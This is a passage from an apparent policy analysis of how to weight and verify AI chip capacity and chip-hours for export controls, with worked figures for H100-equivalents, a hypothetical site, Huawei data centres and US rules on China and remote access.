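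$$n_{\text{China}}\,w \le 0.5\,n_{\text{US}}\,w \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n_{\text{China}} \le 0.5\,n_{\text{US}}$$

An exporter that had sold a million H200s in the United States could send 500,000 to China and Macau, and officials could check this by counting chips, without a common scale. The weights would matter only if one application covered chip models with different scores and the bureau pooled them. The text seems to allow that, although IAPS reads the limit as applying to each model separately.

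The count runs from the model's first US sale to the date of the application, so each new US sale raises the ceiling. In January 2026, IAPS estimated the ceiling at about 900,000 "H200-equivalents" and expected it to grow by 150,000 a quarter at first. To combine Nvidia's and AMD's chips into one total, analysts had to use the weighting that the rule mostly avoids. Outsiders can't check the H200 count because Nvidia doesn't report the H200 separately. Exporters tell the bureau how many units they have shipped, and the bureau says it will routinely verify these numbers.

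A cap on a country's total computing capacity would need a common scale for different chips. In December 2025 John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on China, proposed limiting China's total AI computing to 10 percent of US capacity, according to ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal*. In his letter, he also considers memory and network bandwidth.

Whether China already exceeds that limit depends on the data. According to the customs and production records summarised in Epoch AI's *AI chips*, 72 percent of the AI computing power sold since 2022 is in the United States and about 10 percent is in China, so China has about 14 percent of the US amount. The supercomputer data in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* give 20 percent. Epoch AI's ownership figures, which leave out smuggled chips, give between 7 and 8 percent using the same 72 percent for the United States,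 well within the limit. The choice between TPP and H100e could shift these shares, but probably by less than the disagreement over how many chips China has. ChinaTalk estimates from supply and demand that China has 2.5 to 2.8 million H100e, more than twice the 1.12 million in the ownership figures.

### World totals and the Horinger estimate

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute (yet)* estimates that about 16 million of the roughly 20 million H100e that chip makers had sold worldwide by the end of 2025 were running, assuming that chips take three months to go from sale to operation. Epoch AI also finds that the capacity sold each quarter has been doubling about every nine months since 2024. Extrapolating that pace gives a total of roughly 40 million H100e sold by the end of September 2026.

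The totals are uncertain in ways that weighting can't fix. Most of Epoch AI's 90 percent ranges for sales run from about two-thirds of the central estimate to one and a half times it. Epoch AI also does not subtract retired chips, because it thinks retirements matter little when most of the stock is new.

Weighted totals can also grow faster than unit counts. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped roughly 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, about 65 percent more than in the second quarter, according to Epoch AI. The combined speed of the chips shipped doubled to 2 million H100e because the newer chips are faster. A verifier who counted only units would have missed about a third of the growth in combined speed.

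Analysts can estimate a data centre's capacity without an inventory of its chips. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* put Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, at 81,000 H100e, with 170 megawatts of power for its computing equipment. According to Xataka, Epoch AI's analysts used satellite images to count and measure the site's cooling units, then estimated how much heat the site could remove and therefore roughly how much electricity its chips could draw. They checked this power estimate against the site's substation and backup generators. They inferred which chips were there from Huawei's sales, allowing for the delay between sale and installation.

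The resulting list contains 104,700 Ascend 910Cs and 7,700 older 910Bs, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates*. At 0.76 H100e each, the 910Cs come to about 79,600 H100e, nearly all of the total. Epoch AI assumes that the buildings are about 76 percent full because that share of racks is reportedly occupied in the surrounding development zone. The match with the 910C's weight is a coincidence. If Huawei had filled every rack, the site would have about 107,000 H100e.

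Epoch AI put Horinger at 7 percent of the capacity of SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, the largest AI data centre it knows of. That is consistent with the 1,112,000 H100e given in Epoch AI's August page *Colossus 2*. By the end of November Epoch AI had raised that figure to 1,475,000, which makes Horinger about 5.5 percent. Such comparisons go out of date quickly because, according to Epoch AI, the largest site's capacity has doubled every seven months since August 2024. IAPS's estimated ceiling for exports to China, 900,000 H200-equivalents, would equal about eleven times Horinger's capacity.

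The gap is much smaller when measured by electricity. Horinger has about 14 percent of Colossus 2's power, but its chips provide only about 480 H100e per megawatt, against about 1,180 at Colossus 2. Power is therefore a poor substitute for knowing the chip models. Based on the power figures in Epoch AI's documentation, Horinger's 170 megawatts could run about 117,000 H100s, or enough Nvidia GB200s to provide about 206,000 H100e.

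The same problem affected Epoch AI's estimate for another Huawei site, at Wuhu in eastern China. On 6 November 2026 Epoch AI cut the site's estimated capacity from 97,000 to 53,000 H100e because its analysts had changed their minds about which chips were inside. The power estimate barely changed, from 199 to 197 megawatts. The new list includes 83,600 Nvidia H20s, which make up nearly half of the chips. Each is worth only 0.15 H100e, so together they supply about a quarter of the capacity. An inspector's list of serial numbers would have told the analysts which chips were there.

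### The invented site's capacity

At the hypothetical site, the inspector has that list. All three chip models double their speed when the bit length halves, so TPP and H100e give the same weights.

| Model | Chips | H100e per chip | Total H100e | Share of chips | Share of capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 10,000 | 1.00 | 10,000 | 53% | 49% |
| Nvidia H200 | 4,000 | 1.00 | 4,000 | 21% | 19% |
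| AMD MI325X | 5,000 | 1.32 | 6,600 | 26% | 32% |
| Total | 19,000 | | 20,600 | 100% | 100% |

The site's installed capacity is about 20,600 H100e, or $4.1 \times 10^{19}$ operations per second at 8 bits and half that at 16 bits. Its TPP is about 326 million, which is a quarter of Horinger's and about 41 percent of what the diffusion rule would have allowed most countries to import over three years.

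The inspector's 300 clean tests left open the possibility that up to about 190 entries were bad. If all of those were missing MI325Xs, the true capacity would be about 20,350 H100e, a little over 1 percent lower. Mistakes in the weights could do far more damage:

| Mistake | Total H100e | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Counting every chip as one H100 | 19,000 | −8% |
| Using the MI325X's 16-bit speed with the H100's 8-bit speed | 17,300 | −16% |
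| Leaving out the AMD chips | 14,000 | −32% |
| Using sparse speeds for the Nvidia chips only | 34,600 | +68% |

A verifier can catch some of these errors by computing each weight twice, once from the 16-bit line of the data sheet and once from the 8-bit line. For these three models the answers should match, so a mismatch means someone copied a wrong number or mixed two precisions. The check misses the error if both numbers assume sparsity, because they are wrong by the same factor. A timed test on a few of the site's chips would expose that error, since no chip can run at twice its dense peak on dense data.

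The test would also show whether the 10,000 H100s were the slower plug-in cards, and if so, the site's total would fall to about 18,250 H100e. If the test included a job that depends on memory speed, it would also reveal a difference between the H100 and H200. The table gives them equal weights because it is based only on arithmetic speed, but the H200 can read its memory over 40 percent faster.

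## Where peak speed misstates what chips can do

The H100 and H200 have the same peak speed, yet for some models an H200 can produce several times as much text per second. A company that serves a chatbot rarely gets near the peak, because the chips spend most of their time waiting for data from memory.

### Why memory limits text generation

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Computertrends' *Amazon představil Trainium3SR*, a report on a new Amazon system, explains that a model answers a request in two phases. In the first, prefill, the model processes the whole prompt and builds a working memory of the conversation, which takes a lot of arithmetic. In the second, decode, it writes the answer one token at a time. For each token, the chip has to load all of the model's weights (the numbers set during training) from memory, so decode speed depends mostly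 on memory bandwidth.

For a single user, this gives a simple upper bound:

$$\text{tokens per second} \le \frac{\text{memory bandwidth}}{\text{size of the model}}$$

A model with 70 billion 8-bit weights fills 70 gigabytes. According to SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference*, an H100 reads its memory at 3,350 gigabytes per second and an H200 at 4,800. Reading all the weights for each token therefore limits the H100 to about 48 tokens per second and the H200 to about 69. Each token takes about two operations per weight, or 140 billion, so either chip could produce about 14,000 tokens per second at its 8-bit peak. With one user, the H100 would run at about a third of one percent of its peak.

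Operators improve on this by serving many users at once. The chip loads the weights once per step and uses them to write one token for every user. But it must also store each user's working memory and read it at every step. Suppose that takes 1 gigabyte per conversation:

| | H100 | H200 |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | 80 GB | 141 GB |
| Conversations that fit beside the model | 10 | 71 |
| Data read per step | 80 GB | 141 GB |
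| Tokens per second for each user | 42 | 34 |
| Tokens per second in total | about 420 | about 2,400 |
| Share of peak arithmetic speed | 3% | 17% |

The H200 produces almost six times as many tokens as the H100, mainly because its memory has room for more conversations. This example is unfavorable to the H100 because the model nearly fills its memory. If eight chips shared one copy of the model, the same calculation would give the H200s only about 1.5 times as many tokens. *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win*, from the venture capital firm Wing, reports a measured difference of 1.9 times from bandwidth alone between chips with equal FLOP/s. Differences in software produced gaps of up to 19 times.

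The sums also leave out the time chips spend exchanging data. In *Inference Economics of Language Models*, Erdil (2025) includes limits from network bandwidth and latency (the delay before a message arrives) and searches for the fastest way to generate text at a given cost. According to Epoch AI's summary, the speed of a conventional model in this analysis rises only with the cube root of memory bandwidth. By that rule, an H200 would generate text for each user about 13 percent faster than an H100. The rule describes how quickly one user gets an answer, while the table also shows how many users a chip can serve.

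### Why training depends on links

Training makes better use of a chip's arithmetic circuits than text generation does. The model processes a large batch of text at once, so the chip can load a block of weights and use it for thousands of tokens before loading the next. Peak speed is therefore a better guide to performance in training.

The largest models don't fit on one chip or one server, so developers spread them over many, and the chips have to exchange intermediate results and weight updates throughout the job. Hardwareluxx's *MLPerf Training v6.1*, a report on a November 2026 round of training benchmarks, notes that performance depends on how well the networks, memory and software work together as well as on the number of chips. TPP ignores the links between chips, so 8,000 H100s in one hall have the same total as 8,000 H100s in a thousand separate server rooms.

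Suppose each eight-chip server holds a copy of the 70-billion-weight model, computes for ten seconds, and then sends its updates to the other servers. At 16 bits per weight, the updates come to 140 gigabytes. Over a data centre network that carries 400 gigabytes per second from each server, sending them takes about a third of a second, and the chips compute for 97 percent of the time. Over a 10-gigabit-per-second internet line, it takes 112 seconds, and the chips compute for 8 percent of the time. Chips scattered across sites and linked this way would do about a twelfth as much training as the same chips in one data centre. Developers can narrow this gap by exchanging updates less often or compressing them.

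ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that Chinese companies can reach roughly one million H100e through the cloud, but argues that they probably can't train large models on them because of latency. A reader's comment under the article doubts that delays between China and a foreign data centre would prevent training. This seems right, because the chips have to exchange data with one another every few seconds, but not with the developer who started the job. The bigger obstacle is that the million H100e are spread over many sites, though a single large site could still train a large model.

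In the November benchmarks, the largest Nvidia entry joined 10,240 GB300s (B300s paired with Nvidia's own processors), the largest Google entry 8,192 TPUs and the largest AMD entry only 128 chips. Companies choose what to submit, so these numbers don't necessarily show the most chips each can join. But Hardwareluxx also associates AMD's small entries with the weak connections between its current chips, which the next generation should improve. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) similarly lists the number of chips Huawei can join into one high-speed system separately from the speed of each chip.

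The invented site's total of 20,600 H100e probably overstates the size of its largest training cluster. Nvidia and AMD chips use different links and software, so the operator is unlikely to combine them in one job. A single job could then use at most 14,000 H100e of Nvidia chips or 6,600 H100e of AMD chips, and less if that maker's chips are on separate networks.

### The Inference Performance Index

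Epoch AI has tried to combine these limits into one score for serving models, the Inference Performance Index, which it published on 9 November 2026. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) presents the index as a way to compare chips "beyond FLOP/s with memory and inter-chip communication".

The index estimates how many requests a chip could handle at once in agentic work, where a model carries out a long task in many steps, according to the Russian article *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026). Each request has 262,000 tokens of context already in working memory and about 1,000 new tokens to process. The estimate depends on arithmetic speed, memory size, memory bandwidth, the speed of the links between chips and support for low-precision arithmetic. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026)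 gives the unit as the GB300-equivalent. A chip's score is thus in effect a ratio:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{requests the chip could serve at once}}{\text{requests a GB300 could serve at once}}$$

The long context makes memory very important. If the working memory took 50 kilobytes per token, each request would need about 13 gigabytes, and an H100 could hold at most six requests, even if the model itself took up no memory.

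Under the index, a GB300 is worth eight H200s, although its peak 8-bit speed is only about 2.5 times as high. The invented site's 4,000 H200s would count as 500 GB300s under the index, compared with about 1,600 by peak speed. Nvidia's next system, the VR200, scores about 2.2.

The index also changes estimates of the world's computing capacity. By the middle of 2026, Nvidia's Blackwell chips supplied about half of the peak computing power but 73 percent of the agentic inference capacity. Per unit of peak speed, they therefore supplied about 2.7 times as much inference capacity as the other chips did on average. Li (2026), in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, combines the index with chip sales and finds that inference capacity grew 4.6 times in a year (90 percent range 4.2 to 5.1), while peak 8-bit speed grew 2.6 times.

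The calculation behind these scores leaves out how mature a chip's software is and how efficiently a particular model runs on it. When Epoch AI checked the calculation against Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, GB300s reached only about half of the predicted throughput. If every chip fell short by half, the ratios between chips' scores would still be right, but a check on one chip can't show whether that happens. Chips with little memory would probably score better on a workload of short questions.

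One system can also have many correct throughput figures. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* explains that when an operator serves more users at once, total output rises but each user waits longer for a token. Nexithon Technologies gives an example from another November benchmark of Nvidia's Vera Rubin system. With 1,536 requests running at once, the system produced about 48,900 tokens per second, or 32 per user. With five requests, it produced about 800 tokens per second, or 161 per user. Ranking chips by throughput therefore requires first fixing the speed that users will accept.

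Huawei's Ascend 950DT shows how much a chip's performance on a real workload can differ from its data sheet. TecnoAndroid's *Huawei Ascend 950DT* puts the chip at 17 percent of the peak 8-bit speed of Nvidia's GB200 and 50 percent of its memory bandwidth. Running a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, the chip reached about 30 percent of the GB200's decode throughput at the same responsiveness, and about a third of Blackwell's speed in prefill. Neither data sheet figure would have predicted both results. DeepSeek had also just raised decode speed on the same chip from about 2,500 to 6,800 tokens per second per card by rewriting software and designing the model to spread over 64 cards instead of 32.

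### Chips designed to fit under a limit

Since October 2022 Nvidia has redesigned its chips for China to comply with US export rules, each time cutting the features measured by the rule in force at the time. The October 2022 rule restricted a chip only if it had both an arithmetic score equivalent to a TPP of at least 4,800 and a link speed of at least 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia made the A800 and H800, which had roughly the arithmetic speed of the A100 and H100 but slower links. Chinese customers bought about 121,000 A800s and 116,000 H800s in a year, according to ChinaTalk, which uses Epoch AI's data.

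The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) closed this route in October 2023. It dropped the link-speed test, so that slower links no longer exempted a fast chip, and added a second measure, performance density:

$$\text{PD} = \frac{\text{TPP}}{\text{chip area in mm}^2}$$

The rule puts a chip under the strictest controls if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its density is at least 5.92. The density test prevents a company from avoiding these controls by dividing an H100 into four smaller chips, each with a TPP of about 4,000, for the buyer to wire back together. The H100 has an area of 814 square millimetres and a density of about 19, and each quarter would have the same density because speed and area would shrink together. The area includes only silicon made with fairly modern processes, so a maker can't lower the density by adding old, cheap silicon.

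A second tier of controls applies to chips with a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, has a TPP of 2,368 and a density of about 2.9. It falls outside this tier because its TPP is just below 2,400 and its density is below 3.2.

The H20 does arithmetic more slowly than an H100 but reads its memory faster, at about 4,000 gigabytes per second. ChinaTalk calls it "arguably more powerful than the H100 for serving inference". Chinese customers probably bought about 1.5 million H20s before sales stopped in April 2025. Those chips total only 224,000 H100e, but if each can serve as many users as an H100, their serving capacity is nearly seven times that figure. On the same assumption, the H20s at Huawei's Wuhu site alone would give the site more serving capacity than one would expect from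 its H100e total.

A chip that complies with a limit is legitimate, and if officials have chosen the right limit, they should be content with chips just below it. The H20 was a problem for the rule because buyers wanted fast memory, which neither TPP nor density measures.

In January 2026 the bureau added a limit on memory bandwidth to its rule on exports to China and Macau. IAPS explains that fast memory helps companies train larger models, use their chips more efficiently and run mixture-of-experts models, which activate only part of their weights for each token. The H200 and MI325X, at 4,800 and about 6,000 gigabytes per second, are under the limit of 6,500. A chip designed like the H20, with modest arithmetic speed and very fast memory, could now exceed the limit. The limits seem to have been set to fit the H200 and MI325X, since the MI325X only just passes the TPP test and a related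 tariff lists only these two models. But the thresholds don't prevent a maker from designing another chip to fit them. The rule also does not limit link speed.

### How a simpler metric won in 2006

US officials had weighed simple and complicated measures before, when trying to control supercomputers. For more than a decade they ranked computers by composite theoretical performance (CTP), measured in millions of theoretical operations per second. In April 2006 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2006) replaced CTP with adjusted peak performance (APP), which the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 40 states that coordinate export controls, had adopted the previous December.

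CTP counted arithmetic on short numbers, an ability that cheap processors had gained to handle sound and video. According to the bureau, including it overstated these processors' value for scientific work by as much as a factor of two. CTP also rated clusters of ordinary processors as highly as specially built vector supercomputers, whose processors apply one instruction to a whole row of numbers at once, although officials considered vector machines more important for national security. Exporters also found the formula hard to calculate.

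APP counts only 64-bit arithmetic and corrects for the type of processor:

$$\text{APP} = \sum_i w_i R_i$$

Here $R_i$ is the peak 64-bit speed of processor $i$ in trillions of operations per second, and $w_i$ is 0.9 for a vector processor and 0.3 for any other. A vector computer reached the new control level of 0.75 at a peak speed of about 0.83 trillion operations per second, and any other computer reached it at 2.5 trillion. The bureau called the 0.3 weight a "rough approximation" of how the two types compared over a range of applications.

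Since 1999, people had suggested several alternatives, from counting processors to formulas that included memory or interconnect bandwidth. The bureau decided that each either had problems of definition or required even more confidential data from manufacturers.

TPP reversed part of the 2006 reform by giving full credit for arithmetic on short numbers. That makes sense for AI, which mostly uses short numbers, but TPP could therefore go out of date, as CTP did, if AI work changes.

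### One number or several

One simple number is useful because two parties who distrust each other can calculate it from a public data sheet, get the same answer, and confirm it with a timed test. Exporters also want simplicity. One commenter complained that only a small group of experts could fully understand the October 2022 rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security disagreed but simplified the calculations. In its comments on the diffusion rule, the Semiconductor Industry Association (2025) asked for controls that are "simple and straightforward" to follow and enforce. Its members sell the chips, so it also had reasons to want lighter rules.

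The association also complained that fixed TPP limits become outdated quickly. The TPP of some members' products had risen nearly fourfold in two years. Lawmakers or officials can address this by updating limits on a schedule, whatever metric the limits use.

The H20 is the best argument for rating chips by more than one number. The 2006 objection that bandwidth is hard to define and that companies keep it secret is weaker for AI chips, because makers advertise memory bandwidth and laboratories already have to confirm it under the January 2026 rule.

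A verifier could set separate limits on several numbers, as the January rule does for TPP and memory bandwidth, and anyone could still check each one. Or it could combine them into an index like Epoch AI's, which is closer to what customers get from a chip but requires everyone to agree on a workload. An operator that handles short prompts could reasonably object to a score based on 262,000 tokens of context.

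Benchmark results would be even harder to write into law because they keep improving on the same hardware. The H100's throughput on one benchmark rose 1.5 times in a year, according to AIwire (2025). In the November 2026 training round, Nvidia's results improved by 20 to 85 percent on unchanged hardware. If a cap were based on measured speed, a software update could put a site over it.

Comparing the chips with an H100 on each published figure shows how much the choice matters:

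| Chip | Peak 8-bit speed | Memory bandwidth | Memory size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Nvidia H200 | 1.00 | 1.43 | 1.76 |
| AMD MI325X | 1.32 | 1.79 | 3.20 |
| Nvidia B200 | 2.27 | 2.39 | 2.25 |
| Nvidia H20 | 0.15 | 1.19 | 1.20 |
| Invented site, in H100s | 20,600 | 24,700 | 33,000 |

Peak 8-bit speed is probably the best main weight for a cap on a country's stock of chips, because nobody knows how the chips will be used. A second cap on total memory bandwidth would stop the country from filling the first cap with H20s. Officials should also count each chip once, when it is finished and in place. The association warned that under the diffusion rule, unfinished chips would count against a country's TPP allowance each time they moved between factories, even though they couldn't yet compute anything.

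For a limit on training, the verifier should use the peak speed in a floating-point format that the chips would train in, and add up only chips on the same fast network. At the invented site, the largest cluster would be 14,000 H100e if an inspector finds that the network joins all of the Nvidia chips. This figure does not account for model FLOP utilization (MFU), the share of peak speed that a training run reaches.

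For a limit on serving models, memory bandwidth is the best of the simple weights, though it still misses differences in memory size and links. An index would handle these better if the rule specified the index's workload and version in advance. The choice of weight could determine whether the invented site complies. Under a cap of 22,000 H100s, it would be within the limit by peak speed but 12 percent over by memory bandwidth.

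## Measuring how many hours the chips run

The invented site has an installed capacity of about 20,600 H100e. Over 30 days, or 720 hours, it could supply at most 14.8 million H100e-hours, with every chip running day and night. Invoices, electricity meters and monitoring software can all show how far below that maximum the site stayed, but they measure different things, and an operator can distort some of them more easily than others.

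### Five states of a chip

People call a chip "in use" when it is anything from plugged in to working flat out. It helps to separate five states:

| State | Meaning | H100e-hours at the invented site |
|---|---|---|
| Installed | In place in the building | 14.8 million |
| Powered | Switched on and able to take work | 14.5 million |
| Allocated | Reserved for a customer or a team | 13.8 million |
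| Active | Running a program | 12.6 million |
| Doing arithmetic | Multiplying and adding | Depends on the program |

The middle rows assume that the average chip is powered for 98 percent of the month, allocated for 93 percent and active for 85 percent. An installed chip may be off because it is broken or because the site is short of electricity. An allocated chip may sit idle while the customer's engineers fix a bug. An active chip may spend most of its time waiting for data from memory, as chips that serve a chatbot do.

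Only active hours count as chip-hours. An operator can truthfully report 93 percent "utilization" because customers have reserved 93 percent of the capacity, but a verifier who treated that figure as activity would overstate the site's use by 1.2 million H100e-hours.

### What "GPU utilization" measures

The most familiar measure of chip activity is "GPU utilization" in nvidia-smi, a program that Nvidia supplies with its drivers. It is the percentage of the last sampling period, a second or less, during which at least one program was running on the chip. It does not measure how much of the chip the program used.

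An H100 has 132 blocks of arithmetic units. A program that keeps only one block occupied produces a reading of 100 percent, although it uses less than 1 percent of the chip. Even when all 132 blocks are occupied, they may all be waiting for memory. The H100 in the earlier chatbot example, which served ten conversations at 3 percent of its peak arithmetic speed, would probably read close to 100 percent. A crashed training job can also read close to 100 percent if every chip is endlessly checking for a message that another chip will never send.

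Nvidia's Data Center GPU Manager, a monitoring tool for large GPU fleets, has finer counters. They include the share of time that the blocks were occupied, that the matrix-multiplication circuits were working, and that the memory was sending or receiving data. These counters are more useful to an operator who wants to know whether it is wasting money.

The crude figure is better for counting chip-hours than its reputation suggests, because it measures activity. A chip that averages 50 percent for two hours has been active for one hour. The figure is also an upper limit on those further down the table, since a chip at zero percent did no arithmetic. Converting active hours into operations requires a separate figure, the chips' model FLOP utilization (MFU).

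### Billing records

Cloud companies charge by the chip-hour, so they already count chip-hours. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), they also collect data on the types of chip, how the network connects them, their power draw and their network traffic, which they use for billing, improving their service and catching fraud. Ansari reports that *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim et al., 2024), which proposed that cloud companies act as intermediaries for regulators, rated collecting this information "highly feasible".

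Billing records give a precise count of rented hours, but they tend to overstate how many hours the chips run. A customer that reserves 1,000 H100s for 30 days pays for 720,000 chip-hours, but uses only 168,000 if it runs them for one week. For a verifier who wants to know whether a customer could have exceeded a limit, overstating use is safer than understating it.

The idea lends itself to a simple alarm. Ansari describes a proposal by Egan and Heim under which providers would add up each customer's chip-hours and raise a warning at set fractions of a legal threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code. The arithmetic for an H100 is short. At its 16-bit peak, the chip performs about $3.6 \times 10^{18}$ operations in an hour, so $10^{25}$ operations, the level at which the EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk, takes at least

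$$\frac{10^{25}}{3.56 \times 10^{18}} \approx 2.8 \text{ million H100-hours}$$

No customer can reach the threshold in 16-bit arithmetic with fewer hours than that, however good its engineers are. Training entirely in 8-bit numbers would lower the minimum to 1.4 million hours, and a cautious provider would set its first warning well below that.

Customers can avoid triggering the alarm by splitting their work among providers. If three providers each sold a million H100-hours to the same company, none of them would see an unusual customer. Ansari names the lack of aggregation across providers as one of the two main gaps in billing data. The other is computing that companies do on their own premises, such as Google's use of its own chips, which doesn't need to produce an invoice.

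Falsifying an invoice usually requires the provider and the customer to cooperate, because the provider wants to bill every hour and the customer wants to pay for as few as possible. If both want to hide the work, they could leave some chips off the bill and settle the difference through another contract. A verifier with access only to the invoices would see nothing wrong.

### Power meters

A chip at work draws far more electricity than an idle one, so a meter on a server rack can show roughly how long the chips were active. If $\bar P$ is the average power over the period, and the verifier knows the power when idle and when active, then the active share of the time is

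$$a = \frac{\bar P - P_{\text{idle}}}{P_{\text{active}} - P_{\text{idle}}}$$

Suppose an eight-H100 server draws 2 kilowatts when idle and 8 kilowatts during a training job, and its meter records 5,112 kilowatt-hours in 30 days. The average draw is 7.1 kilowatts, so the server was active 85 percent of the time.

The accuracy of the estimate depends on the two reference figures. If the job actually draws 9 kilowatts, the same reading means 73 percent, and if it draws 7.5, the reading means 93 percent. Frequent readings help because the verifier can see power rise when a job starts and fall when it stops. With only a monthly total, the verifier can't distinguish a server that worked at full power for half the month from one that worked at reduced power throughout.

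Published energy figures can also be calculated from chip-hours, in which case they can't independently confirm those hours. Ansari cites BLOOM, an open language model from 2022, as an example of the sustained power draw that reveals a training run, at roughly 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day. BLOOM's developers used 384 Nvidia A100s, each rated at 400 watts, which would use 3,686 kilowatt-hours a day at full power. The match suggests that someone multiplied chip-hours by rated power to get Ansari's figure.

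A meter for a whole site measures computing power less precisely than one on a rack because it also includes cooling, lighting and storage. If a site draws 30 megawatts and the verifier doesn't know whether the overhead adds 20 or 30 percent to the computing load, the load could be 25 megawatts or 23. Cooling equipment, which Epoch AI used to estimate Horinger's capacity, gives an even less precise estimate, because a chiller's size doesn't show how heavily it was used in a given month.

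Power readings also don't show what kind of work the chips are doing. Climate simulations and financial models can draw as much power as AI training, and Ansari finds no published study of how often power-based detection would mistake one for the other.

Utility bills are hard for an operator to alter, since another company issues them, but they leave out electricity from on-site generators. Rack meters measure that electricity too, provided the operator can't tamper with them. An operator can also lower the power limit on each chip, which usually reduces speed by a smaller percentage than it reduces electricity use. A verifier who assumed normal power when calculating hours from electricity use would then count too few hours.

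In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) propose power meters and similar sensors as one of six separate ways for states to check large-scale computing. The meters would provide an estimate of total use, and secure computers would check whether the declared jobs add up to it. The sensors could be fitted to existing chips, a large advantage over methods that need a new chip design. But Baker and colleagues list several unsolved engineering problems, including how to build tamper-proof enclosures for servers and how to predict the power draw of a given job. They expect that operators could get around the technical checks until there is substantial progress on these problems.

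### Chips without electricity

A shortage of power can keep chips idle for months, during which they contribute no chip-hours. In late 2025 Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said in a podcast interview that the company was now short of powered buildings to plug chips into, rather than short of chips.

A verifier can also use the size of the power supply to set a ceiling on chip-hours. Epoch AI's figures for Horinger imply about 1.45 kilowatts of computing power supply per H100. If the invented site had only 10 megawatts for its 14,000 Nvidia chips, the operator could run about 6,900 of them at once at normal power. Over 30 days, that would allow about 5 million chip-hours instead of 10 million. The operator could run more chips by lowering their power limits, but each would run somewhat slower, so the power supply limits total work more firmly than chip-hours.

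### Monitoring software and Fleet Intelligence

Software on the servers can record each chip's activity every few seconds. This telemetry is the most detailed source of data on chip-hours, and it can also show roughly what sort of work a chip was doing. Ansari reports that classifiers trained on data from an MIT computing cluster used signals such as power, network traffic and memory bandwidth to recognise AI training with 95 percent accuracy across ten model designs. That result came from cooperative conditions, and nobody has systematically tested the classifiers against operators who disguise their work. Accuracy also falls when a job is spread across several providers.

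Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence collects this kind of data. Customers install the software themselves, and it uses readings from the GPUs to track the "health, integrity and inventory" of a fleet, according to an Nvidia statement quoted by TRT World before the software's release. When Nvidia announced the service in December 2025, it said the service tracks power use, utilization, memory bandwidth, the condition of the links between chips, overheating, software settings and errors. The software sends its readings to an online portal that Nvidia hosts, where the customer can view them.

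The readings therefore leave the operator's building, but a regulator doesn't necessarily get them. According to IANS, Nvidia's new requirement for foreign neoclouds concerns identity and location. Requiring utilization data would go further, and cloud companies would probably resist it, because a minute-by-minute record of activity shows how much business they have and when their customers train models.

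A copy on Nvidia's servers would still help an auditor, because an operator who sent a reading in March couldn't quietly change it in June. But the operator controls the machine that the program runs on and could falsify the reading before sending it. The signatures in Fleet Intelligence cover the chip's firmware, and H100s and H200s don't provide even those, so the utilization figures have no cryptographic authentication. The H100's own performance counters don't solve this. Ansari judges them the weakest basis for metering against a determined cheat because Nvidia designed them for debugging and software can reach them through the firmware. Signed readings from the chip itself would solve part of the problem.

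An operator could evade measurement more simply by disabling the program during an undeclared job. Readings could also be missing because the server was off or the program crashed. If readings were missing for 5 percent of the invented site's hours, the verifier wouldn't know what happened in about 740,000 H100e-hours. It could count those hours as active unless another source, such as a rack meter, showed that the chips were idle.

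### How busy large clusters are

Operators rarely publish activity data, and the figures they do release come mostly from training runs that went well. Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model in 2024 on up to 16,384 H100s. Over one 54-day period, unexpected faults interrupted the job 419 times, about once every three hours. Meta still reported useful progress more than 90 percent of the time, since its software restarted most runs automatically from saved copies.

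Utilization can be lower on ordinary clusters that many teams share. Microsoft researchers studied about 96,000 jobs on an internal cluster in 2017 and found that the GPUs allocated to them averaged only about 52 percent utilization. Many of those jobs were small experiments on much older chips, so the figure is a poor guide to a modern training site, but it does show how far GPU activity can fall below allocation when nobody has tuned the jobs.

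At the invented site, the chips are active for 12.6 million of the 13.8 million H100e-hours that customers have reserved, or 91 percent. That is close to the share in Meta's run, so 85 percent of installed hours is a reasonable assumption for a site that mostly trains large models, but a high one for a cloud company with hundreds of small customers. Demand for chatbots falls at night, which leaves chips idle unless the operator has other work for them.

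### What the remote-access rule asks of cloud companies

The Commerce Department has begun to regulate what customers do with chips after delivery. Its rule on remote access took effect on 19 November 2026. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the rule targets overseas data centres that give a significant volume of computing power to companies based in Macau or "Country Group D:5", the group of countries under a US arms embargo, which includes China. An exporter of advanced chips needs a licence if it knows the chips are going to such a data centre. The data centre itself needs one if it starts serving those customers later, because the bureau treats a change of use as a transfer.

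The threshold is 12 million "aggregate TPP", the sum of the chips' TPP scores. That is 758 H100s or 575 MI325Xs, and under 4 percent of the invented site. It is less than half of the 26.9 million TPP that a buyer could once receive each year under the low-processing exception. The new rule abolished that exception along with the rest of the diffusion rule, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains.

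The threshold adds up chip ratings, so it measures capacity and not how long the chips run. A Chinese company that rented 800 H100s for an afternoon would exceed it, while one that rented 700 for a year would not. At their 16-bit peak, those 700 chips could perform $2.2 \times 10^{25}$ operations in that year, more than twice the EU's threshold. This saves the bureau from having to audit hours, but a customer can do a lot of computing under the limit by renting chips for a long time.

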